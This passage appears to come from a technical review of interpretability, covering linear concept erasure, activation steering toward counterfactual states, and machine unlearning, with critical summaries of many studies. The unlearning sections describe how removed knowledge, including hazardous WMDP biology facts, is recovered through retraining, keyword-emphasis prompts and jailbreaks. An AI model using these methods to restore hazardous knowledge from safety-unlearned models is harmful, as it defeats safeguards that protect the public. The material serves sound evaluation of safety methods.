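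That doesn't explain why scrubbing harmed Pythia more than LLaMA. *LEACE* gives no reason, and the two families differ in architecture and training data. The number of edits alone doesn't explain the gap, because the smallest Pythia model has the fewest layers and its loss still exceeded 2.66. Erasers fitted to shuffled labels, like the control in the astronomy study, would show how much damage the procedure does when it doesn't target part of speech. Another test would retrain only the output layer on the scrubbed states. If the loss then fell well below 2.66, the states must have held useful information that the original output layer decoded incorrectly.

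*LEACE* also suggests scrubbing a network during training, so that its weights adapt to the missing information. This could prevent the misreading, but training might lead the network to store the property in a purely nonlinear form that the erasers can't remove.

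## Setting a property to a new value

Setting a property to a chosen value is harder than erasing it, because the edited state should match the one the network would have had if the property had taken that value and everything else had stayed the same. An edit can change a probe's reading, or even the network's output, without producing that state.

### What the edited state should match

In the earlier example, the state is $x = (s+n,\, n)$, where $s = \pm 1$ is the signal and $n is independent noise. Changing $s$ from $-1$ to $+1$ should change the state from $(-1+n,\, n)$ to $(1+n,\, n)$, so the right edit adds $(2, 0)$, the difference between the class averages.

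A probe with weights $(1,-1)$ gives the same reading for many other edits. It subtracts the second entry from the first, so adding any vector whose first entry exceeds its second by 2 changes the reading from $-1$ to $+1$. The shortest such vector is $(1,-1)$, which lies along the reading direction. Adding it produces $(n,\, n-1)$, the state of an input with $s = +1$ and noise $n-1$. The edit sets $s$ correctly but also shifts $n$ by one standard deviation. The table shows the case $n = 0.5$.

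| Edit | State | Probe's reading | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.5 |
| Add (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | +1 | 0.5 |
| Add (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |

The probe can't detect the mistake because its weights cancel the noise. A later layer that uses $n$ for something else would receive the wrong value.

Adding a fixed vector also works only if the property doesn't already have the desired value. If $s$ is already $+1$, adding $(2,0)$ gives $(3+n,\, n)$, for which the probe outputs 3, a value that no input has. Applying LEACE first, which returns $(n, n)$, and then adding $(1, 0)$ works for both starting values.

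When a property is set to a new value, some of the features that accompany it in real data should change too, and others should not. If the subject of "The keys are" had been singular, the verb would probably have been singular too, but the topic would have been the same. Unlike averages over a dataset, pairs of inputs that differ only in the intended way distinguish these two kinds of feature, because the network's state for the second input is the counterfactual state for the first.

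### Decodability and steerability in a robot

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, turn the counterfactual standard into a measurement. They studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that receives camera images, the position of a robot arm and a written instruction, and outputs movements. They define three properties of a probe:

- **Weak decodability:** the probe is accurate on new data of the kind it was trained on.
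- **Strong decodability:** the same probe, without retraining, remains accurate when a change to the input changes the property. For example, a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction should give a new answer when the instruction names a different object.
- **Steerability:** shifting the state until the probe gives the counterfactual reading makes the model act as it would on the counterfactual input.

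Let $\zeta(x)$ be the property's value for an input $x$, let $T(x)$ be the changed input, and let $z(x)$ be the hidden state. For a probe with weights $w$, the steered state is

$$\tilde z(x) = z(x) + \frac{\zeta(T(x)) - \zeta(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The steering error is the average distance between the model's actions from $\tilde z(x)$ and its actions from $z(T(x))$. In the worked example, with $w = (1,-1)$ and a desired change of 2, the formula adds $(1,-1)$, so it tests steering along the reading direction. This can fail even if steering along another direction would work.

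The property they studied was progress through a task, measured by the fraction of time remaining. A probe on the first layer of the language part predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.95. But the probe's readings hardly changed when the instruction named an apple instead of a pear, so task progress was only weakly decodable at that layer. They trained another probe, at layer 10, on examples with swapped instructions, labelled as showing no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data was only 0.33.

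Bhardwaj and colleagues then shifted the first layer's state until the original probe indicated 20% more progress. Probes on later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions stayed far from those recorded at the later point in the demonstration. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable but not steerable. However, they tested decoding and steering with different probes, and the output of the one they steered with had not depended on the instruction. Matching the later actions is also a demanding test, because the arm and the objects have moved by then, and shifting the state along one direction can't supply a new camera image.

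### Reversing a covariance

For linear edits, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, extend the theory of LEACE from erasing a property to switching it. Instead of setting the covariance with the label to zero, a switch reverses it:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z) = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z).$$

The smallest edit that satisfies this is LEACE with the subtracted part doubled,

$$r(x) = x - 2\,W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

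In the worked example, LEACE subtracts $(s, 0)$, so the switch subtracts $(2s, 0)$ and returns $(-s+n,\, n)$. This is the exact counterfactual state for both values of $s$.

A common steering method reflects the state instead, replacing $h$ with $h - 2(h \cdot v)\,v$, where $v$ is the difference of class means scaled to length one. In the example, $v = (1,0)$ and the result is $(-s-n,\, n)$, so the reflection also reverses the noise in the first entry. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the reflection is the best linear switch when the states have mean zero and their entries are uncorrelated with equal variance.

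Reversing the covariance doesn't guarantee a counterfactual state. It reverses the difference between the two class averages, while minimising the edit keeps the overall average unchanged. Suppose 10% of examples have the property and $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages. The edit moves the average of the examples with the property from $0.9\,\delta$ above the overall average to $0.9\,\delta$ below it. This overshoots, because before the edit the examples without the property average only $0.1\,\delta$ below. The two averages swap exactly only if the classes are equally common.

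A switch also does nothing to a property that affects only the spread of the states. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the covariance is zero, so there is nothing to reverse. Turning singular states into plural ones would require multiplying them by 3.

Developers often want to replace one concept with another in only one direction, when most inputs contain neither. For this, MidSteer uses separate labels $Z_1$ for the source concept and $Z_2$ for the target, and requires

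$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_2).$$

If the target never occurs, the right side is zero and the edit is LEACE. If the target is simply the absence of the source, the edit is the switch above. In general, with $c_i = W\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_i)$, the solution is

$$r(x) = x + \frac{c_1 \cdot W(x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{\lVert c_1 \rVert^2}\; W^{+}(c_2 - c_1).$$

The fraction measures how strongly the state expresses the source concept, and the edit moves the state towards the target in proportion to it. A state with no component along $c_1$ does not change.

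Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on SDXL, an image generator, by replacing horses with motorcycles. The table shows a separate model's scores for how well the images matched each word.

| Edit | Asked for a horse: horse | Asked for a horse: motorcycle | Asked for a motorcycle: horse | Asked for a motorcycle: motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
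| LEACE switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

All three edits turned horses into motorcycles, but the reflection and the LEACE switch also turned motorcycles into horses.

They also tried to make a chat model, Llama 2 7B, helpful instead of toxic. With each method at its highest strength, the toxicity score fell from 0.371 to 0.281 with MidSteer and to 0.346 with the LEACE switch, but rose to 0.380 with the reflection. MidSteer left the helpfulness score unchanged. However, MidSteer was used at strength 5, which moves the state five times as far as the covariance condition requires. The theorem doesn't cover edits of that size, so the result supports the direction of the edit but doesn't show that the edit is optimal.

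### Detecting a fake entity and refusing to answer

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model, about places and things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated fake from real entities perfectly, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about fake entities.

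They measured the angle between a direction that detects fake entities and one that causes refusals. They built both from the model's output layer, which has a vector for each token. Moving a state along a token's vector makes that token more likely. For detection, they averaged the vectors of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "Paris". For refusal, they averaged the vectors of words such as "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes".

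The cosine between the detection and refusal directions was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models from three families. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Galeone and colleagues instead used the difference between the average states for fake and real entities as the detection direction, its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. They interpret the similar values across models as a regularity in how language models separate knowing from acting.

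The choice of words may explain that regularity. "I" is on the positive side of both lists, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors of different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11 in any model tested with the same words, with or without instruction tuning. The measured cosines were 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after it.

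Output format, by contrast, could be changed with a single direction. When asked for structured data in the JSON format, Gemma always enclosed it in code-block marks. One direction separated states with and without these marks. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks in every test query, while none of 100 random directions did. The cosine between the detection and control directions is 1 only because Galeone and colleagues, who describe the two as aligned, used the same vector for both. A direction computed from the average states with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to that vector.

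They therefore reject the cosine as a predictor of whether a behaviour can be steered. Llama 3.2 1B has a cosine of 0.20 and already refuses to answer questions about fake entities. It is more informative to check whether the direction that steers a behaviour can also detect it. The format direction did so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction had an AUROC of only about 0.7.

The counterfactual standard suggests why pushing along a detection direction might not produce refusals. The model's state already encodes that the entity is fake, so the push doesn't set a new value, and Gemma usually makes something up when the state has that value. Adding the difference between the average states for fake and real entities made refusals rarer. A test of overwriting would instead start with a question about a real place, change the state to "fake", and check whether the model answers as it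 does for fake places.

Galeone and colleagues also steered with a mixture of the two directions, rotated 15° from detection towards refusal. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrongful refusal in 55 questions about real things. It is unclear whether the rotation mattered, because this test compared the rotated direction only with no edit. In a smaller test with 20 fake entities, every angle from 0° to 90° led to refusals 80 to 90% of the time (85% with no rotation).

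### Correcting medical errors

Medical researchers hope to use information that a probe can read to correct a model's mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this with 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%, while a linear probe on its states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

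They tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model built to let users adjust a separate number for each of thousands of medical concepts. The other three edited Qwen's states, one of them using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each state as a combination of features, ideally only a few, from a large learned list.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
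|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Caught-minus-missed direction, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Caught-minus-missed direction, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last edit corrected more cases than it damaged, and it left 76% of the errors. At strength 1, the same edit corrected 5 hazards and a random direction corrected 7, so the gain at strength 10 needs to be compared with that of a random edit of the same size. Basu and colleagues count four methods, but the last two rows both use the average state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones, at neighbouring layers. The sparse autoencoder's failure is also weak evidence, because the edit changed 20 features when an average of 1,455 were active at each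 token.

The probe's score probably overstates how much information about hazards can be read from Qwen. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised whether a physician had written the case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The study also calculates its headline gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards detected from an AUROC, which is a different measure.

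*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined a kind of error called overthinking. Llama 3.1 8B answered each medical exam question ten times. If at least 60% of its answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the long wrong ones as overthinking. A probe distinguished these from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type.

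Liu tried 29 versions of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. One version had a separate direction for each of three types of error and chose among them according to the state. It changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). The edits still changed 38 to 56% of answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail. Steering along the overthinking direction caused at least twice as many new errors as corrections.

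Liu's explanation is that overthinking shares its direction with the computation that solves the task. For each of the three error types, Liu subtracted the average state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. About 88% of each resulting vector lay along a direction common to all three. This figure measures similarity between error types, so it doesn't by itself establish an overlap with the computation of answers. The other evidence is that accuracy fell by 12.1 points when Liu steered every question along the common direction, and by 3.6 points when Liu deleted the overthinking direction. Ten random deletions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average.

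Liu's abstract calls this deletion LEACE, but it was an orthogonal projection along the difference of means. A version that accounted for how the states vary within each class lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Some of the 3.6-point drop may therefore come from damage to other information that LEACE would avoid.

Timing is another possible explanation. The probe read the model's state at the end of a finished answer, when it was too late to change the answer. A probe that read the state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored only 54.4%, against 50% for guessing. The state that reveals the mistake may not exist yet at the point where steering would have to be applied.

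An edit meant to correct answers also has no single target value, because the right answer may be A for one question and C for another. As in the agreement example, no single added vector corrects both. An edit that depends on the state, like the conditional autoencoder's, avoids this limit. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to edit each state, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 140 corrections and 104 new errors. The probe was more useful for deciding when not to answer, since withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest probe confidence raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points.

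### Copies at many positions

An edit can set a property correctly in one place and still fail because other copies keep the old value. Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, using prompts that define a task through five worked examples, such as "cat" followed by "CAT". A simple classifier identified the task, out of eight possibilities, with 100% accuracy from the model's state at the last token of the examples.

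They replaced that state in Llama 3.2 3B with the average state from prompts for another task. If the state controlled which task the model performed, this should have made the model switch to the other task, but it didn't at any of the 28 layers. Setting the state to zero at layer 14 didn't lower the model's accuracy either, so the model didn't need the copy at that layer.

Replacing the states at all the example tokens at layer 8 was much more effective. In the best case, which Cheng and Zhang tested with 50 inputs, the model switched tasks 96% of the time. Replacing only the states at the tokens of the examples' answers worked 94% of the time, while replacing only those at the tokens of the examples' inputs never worked. The edit had to cover nearly all the answers, since replacing the states at one to three positions had no effect and replacing them at ten worked 10% of the time.

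The 96% comes from one pair of tasks, capitalising a word and repeating it. Across all 56 ordered pairs the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. The model never switched between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop at the end, although both tasks use the same operation. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the states hold a template for the output rather than an abstract task. Editing many positions was necessary in these experiments but usually not sufficient.

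### Steering towards an answer that no decoder finds

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite pattern with function vectors. Nadaf builds each vector by averaging the final token's state over prompts with correct examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the state for a new prompt without examples can make the model do the task.

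Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 combinations. He counted a combination as steerable if the vector led to correct answers more than 10% of the time. He tested decodability with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the states of earlier layers. He counted the answer as decodable if, without steering, it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the best layer in more than 10% of cases.

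In 10 of the 72 combinations, the vector steered the model but the logit lens didn't find the answer. The reverse happened in only 3. Nadaf tried a version of the lens with a simple correction for each layer on 14 of the gaps, and it closed 1. A nonlinear probe with a control task found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, and no decoder he tried found it in the other 5.

The vector specifies the task, while the decoders test for the answer, so this doesn't mean that one can write a property that isn't there to be read. When the model hasn't been given the task of producing antonyms, a middle layer needn't hold the antonym of "hot". Once the vector specifies the task, later layers can compute the answer from the word. Nadaf also found that the vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens could read answers only in layers 28 to 32. Even vectors that led to the right answer over 90%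 of the time didn't favour any sensible set of tokens when he passed them through the output layer.

Differences in the prompts and in the tokens edited may explain why Nadaf's results, which came from changing only one position, also seem to conflict with those of Cheng and Zhang. Nadaf's prompts contained no examples that could counteract the vector. Cheng and Zhang left the examples of the original task in the prompt, and the model could still read the old task from the positions they didn't edit.

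### The subspace illusion

An output that changes as intended can still mislead about what the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens when researchers patch only one direction of a state. For a direction $v$ of length one, the patch gives input B the component that input A has along $v$:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

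Suppose a state has two entries. The first is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the property, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero for every real input. Let A have the state $(1, 0)$ and B the state $(-1, 0)$, and patch along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds $(1,1)$ to B's state, producing $(0, 1)$. The second entry is now nonzero, and the model responds as if B had A's value.

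The patch used the first entry to measure the difference between the inputs and the second to change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second direction dormant. The patch fails the counterfactual standard, under which B's state should have become $(1,0)$. Replacing B's whole state with A's produces $(1,0)$ and doesn't change the output.

Such directions are likely in the hidden units of an MLP. The matrix that converts these units' activity into an update to the residual stream maps many directions to zero, but activity along those directions can still carry information about the property. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where a model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their automated search for directions with the desired effect found one in an MLP layer that, according to earlier research, contributes almost nothing to the task. The same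 search also found a direction in the residual stream, and their further experiments confirmed that this one is part of the model's normal computation.

Another possible interpretation of the example is that the state carries the property along two directions whose effects normally cancel, since patching along $(1,-1)$ would have the opposite effect, setting the second entry to $-1$. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general explanation because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

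Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is mostly about which directions count as explanations. The state $(0,1)$ is wrong for overwriting under either interpretation, because no input with A's value produces it.

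### Steering compared with prompting

A developer who only wants to change what a model writes may not need the counterfactual state. *AxBench* (2025) compares methods for this purpose on Gemma 2 models. The difference of class means was best at detecting concepts, but prompting steered the models better than any method that edits hidden states. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

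*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly disputes this last result. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to choose the autoencoder's features, the autoencoder scored close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. The earlier result may therefore reflect how researchers chose the features more than what the features can do.

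Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, also found an advantage for prompting. They tried to make four language models mention simple topics, such as coffee or chess, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. Editing a state through the logit lens generally worked better than using probes or sparse autoencoders. But edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better balance between mentioning the topic and staying coherent. This may be because a prompt changes all positions and layers together, and the network produces every resulting state from a real input.

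Edits can also aim for states of that kind. Suppose a model's states for the seven days of the week lie on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no fixed vector moves every day forward by one. A straight line from Monday to Thursday also passes through the inside of the circle, where no day's state lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* examines such curved arrangements in language models and in a video-prediction model. In its experiments, edits optimised to move the model's behaviour along a natural path produced states that followed the curve of the unedited ones.

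## Removing knowledge from the weights

Edits to hidden states leave a model's knowledge in its weights, which unlearning tries to remove. Most unlearning methods stop the model from giving the unwanted answers, but they can do this without deleting any of the knowledge.

### Deletion and suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the training text would have contained the other year and the trained weights would have come out slightly different. Deletion is complete if nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year was in the training text. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

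$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

This is the same condition as perfect erasure, applied to weights instead of hidden states. A model satisfies it if it is retrained from scratch on text that never reveals the answer. The definition covers only facts that a model can't guess from its other knowledge. An organisation's founding date, for example, can be partly guessed, since anyone who knows roughly what the organisation does can rule out the Middle Ages.

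Suppression leaves a fact in the weights but keeps it from affecting the output. As a toy example, suppose a model stores each of many yes-or-no facts as a number $m_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and answers with the sign of $g\,m_i$. The gate $g$ is a single number shared by all the facts, and the model guesses when $g\,m_i$ is zero. Setting either $g$ or every $m_i$ to zero makes the model guess on every question.

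| Edit | Gate | Stored facts | Answers | Other facts after retraining on half of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | $g = 0$ | unchanged | guesses | return |
| Deletion | $g = 1$ | all $m_i = 0$ | guesses | stay lost |

Retraining the suppressed model on half of the facts raises $g$, which brings back the other half too. In the model with deleted facts, retraining changes only the $m_i$ of the facts being retrained.

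### What the tests can show

The easiest test is to ask the model questions. An answer it couldn't have guessed shows that the knowledge is still there, but a failure to answer may depend on the phrasing. Deeb and Roger cite a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books but revealed information when researchers changed the format of the questions, and another, unlearned with a method called RMU, that withstood many automated attacks but not hand-written ones.

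Probes on hidden states can find knowledge that the model doesn't express, but only if the network computes it for the current input. In the toy model, the states after the closed gate contain nothing about the facts, although the weights contain all of them. Probes on RMU models do score poorly, but a failed probe doesn't show that decoders outside its family would also fail.

A relearning test changes the model's weights by briefly retraining it. In the simplest form of the test, the retraining data include the facts being tested, so the model may just be learning them again. Counting the training steps helps only if the count can be compared with how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. Some removal methods also aim to slow down retraining, so a high step count may not mean that the knowledge was deleted.

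Deeb and Roger avoid these problems by splitting the unlearned facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. They choose independent facts, so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. Whatever the model recovers about $V$ must have been in its weights before the retraining. They checked this with invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays before training on $T$ scored at most 31.2% on $V$ afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

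The test can prove that knowledge was suppressed but not that it was deleted. If every fact in the toy model had its own gate, retraining on $T$ would open only the gates for $T$, and the facts in $V$ would stay hidden in the weights. The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

### How RMU works

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on hidden states during training. It uses text on the unwanted topic and ordinary text that the model should still handle well. Let $h(x)$ be the state at a chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ the state the original model had there, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a scale. Training minimises the average of

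$$\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2.$$

The first term drives the states for unwanted text towards one meaningless vector. The second keeps the states for ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

If the first term reached zero, every token of unwanted text would have the same state at that layer, and no decoder could read anything from it. This would erase the information from the hidden states but not from the weights. The loss depends only on the computation up to the chosen layer, so training never changes the weights of later layers. Any facts stored in those later layers remain, but the layers no longer receive the states that would retrieve them. Probes can therefore fail on a model whose knowledge is recoverable.

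### Retraining on half-forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger ran their test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

- **Years:** major events of the 20th century and when they happened.
- **MMLU:** exam questions from a standard benchmark, which they grouped into ten categories with little overlap.
- **WMDP-Deduped:** questions about hazardous knowledge from another benchmark, WMDP, without those that test the same information twice or require a skill.
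- **Random Birthdays:** invented people and birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

They split each set into parts of 157 questions, retrained on four parts and tested on a fifth, then repeated this with a different test part. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove the fact itself, not just one wording of it.

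Besides RMU, they tried two methods that work on the model's outputs. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less likely and ordinary text more likely, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is gradient ascent, the simplest method, which only trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. The other method trains the model on false statements, one for each incorrect option. For every method, they chose settings under which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep.

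RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the unwanted facts, and training on false statements lowered it less. Retraining then brought accuracy on $V$ back close to its original level for all three sets of facts from pretraining. The recovery rate is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T},$$

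and it was at least 88% for every method. The rate doesn't subtract correct guesses, which makes it look somewhat higher than the share of knowledge recovered. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 62%, or 81% of the original's margin over guessing. The accuracies also have a sampling error of up to about 5.5 percentage points. Neither correction changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

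For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate after gradient difference or training on false statements was below 35%, about the same as for a model that had never learned them. After RMU, it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of facts taught this way. If they are right, studies that teach a model invented facts and then remove them overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

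The need to preserve other knowledge does not seem to explain why these methods failed to remove the unwanted facts. RMU left most of those facts recoverable even at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%. Gradient methods with no retain term often did too.

Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining can expose facts hidden one by one, using a model whose weights were certain to contain the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they froze that half and trained the second half to hide some birthdays and keep others, so the model couldn't just block the whole topic. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, against 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%. They also tested a model designed to resist fine-tuning. Once they had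 searched longer for good training settings, it recovered as much accuracy as the original model did with the same retraining.

### Why prompts restore knowledge in some models and not in others

Retraining changes the weights, so it makes a new model. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowledge comes back if only the prompt changes. They applied six unlearning methods to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using news articles, the Harry Potter books and the biology part of WMDP.

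They first measured how much each token of a question contributes to the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the contribution of token $x_i$ is

$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\},\, y),$$

where $\mathrm{LP}$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, and the second term leaves $x_i$ out of the prompt. The tokens with the largest contributions are the question's keywords. When a model still answered a news question correctly after unlearning, it relied on nearly the same keywords as before in 69.6% of cases. When it no longer answered correctly, the figure was 35.4%. For the multiple-choice questions in WMDP the two figures were much closer, at 24.3% and 18.0%.

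Next they added a short instruction that emphasised the original keywords. The table gives the share of forgotten answers that were recovered. The sampling row is for a comparison method that leaves the prompt unchanged and draws several answers at random.

| | News | Books | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, average of six methods | 33.8% | 15.3% | 31.3% |
| Keyword emphasis, average of six methods | 51.2% | 30.7% | 54.4% |
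| Keyword emphasis, least recoverable method | 9.5% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Keyword emphasis, most recoverable method | 83.3% | 50.0% | 65.2% |

On all three datasets, the unwanted knowledge was most recoverable after the method that trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted text, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. After RMU, the knowledge was least recoverable on news and books but among the most recoverable on WMDP, at 63.4%.

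These rates are generous, because Zhang and colleagues tried several combinations of keywords for each question, and repeated attempts at a four-option question can find the right answer by luck. Repeated sampling also makes several attempts, but it recovered much less. The keywords also come from the original model, so a person who had only the unlearned model would have to guess them. The news and book results are a better measure of what the weights still hold, because those questions have no options to guess from.

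Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive removal requests on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. The text to be removed consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. The accuracy is presumably the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on unwanted text |
|---|---|
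| Original | 78.90% |
| After unlearning | 0.00% |
| With weights rounded to four bits | 0.00% |
| With five examples from the unwanted text in the prompt | 0.01% |
| With paraphrased prompts | 0.03% |
| With a known jailbreak prompt | 0.03% |
| After retraining on the unwanted text | 78.21% |

Quantization, which rounds the weights, was tested because earlier researchers had found that it can undo unlearning, presumably by wiping out small changes to the weights. Here, retraining restored almost all of the knowledge, but quantization and prompting restored none of it.

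The results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues chose settings that kept their models useful, while the Yi-6B model had lost nearly all its abilities. A useful model still processes prompts normally, so a better prompt can steer it to the stored answer. Even at a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut Yi-6B's accuracy on text it was supposed to keep from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model solved no arithmetic word problems. Because the Yi-6B model could no longer use prompts, its failure under prompting is not evidence that the information was deleted.

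Zhang and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained beyond the recommended settings, and the models ignored the whole prompt and wrote nonsense. They trace this to a loss that penalises all the tokens in a passage alike. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" relate to the unwanted fact, but training also pushes the model away from "when", "did" and "get". None of the six methods, at any point in training, left little knowledge recoverable while doing little damage to the model. RMU was less prone to collapse than the others, but further training didn't reduce how much knowledge could be recovered.

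### How far retraining can be trusted

Retraining Yi-6B on the unwanted text can teach the model that text again, which weakens the recovery result. The test with sets $T$ and $V$ was designed to avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues also retrained on other data, in amounts measured relative to the unwanted text.

| Amount of data | Unwanted text | Text meant to be kept | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
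| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated text raised the model's accuracy on the unwanted abstracts and code from zero to 65.7%, though that text can't have taught the model their contents. This is good evidence that the collapse destroyed much less than it appeared to, but weaker evidence that the model remembered those particular documents. A competent language model predicts many of the tokens in a scientific abstract it has never seen, so part of the recovery may be the return of general ability. Comparing the model with one that never trained on the documents would separate general ability from memory of them.

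Unlearning can also do damage that retraining doesn't repair. The next table shows gradient ascent on Yi-6B at three learning rates, again with 100 requests followed by retraining on the unwanted text. The distance is how far the average hidden state moved from its original position, averaged over layers. It is measured in the plane of the two directions along which the original states vary most.

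| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

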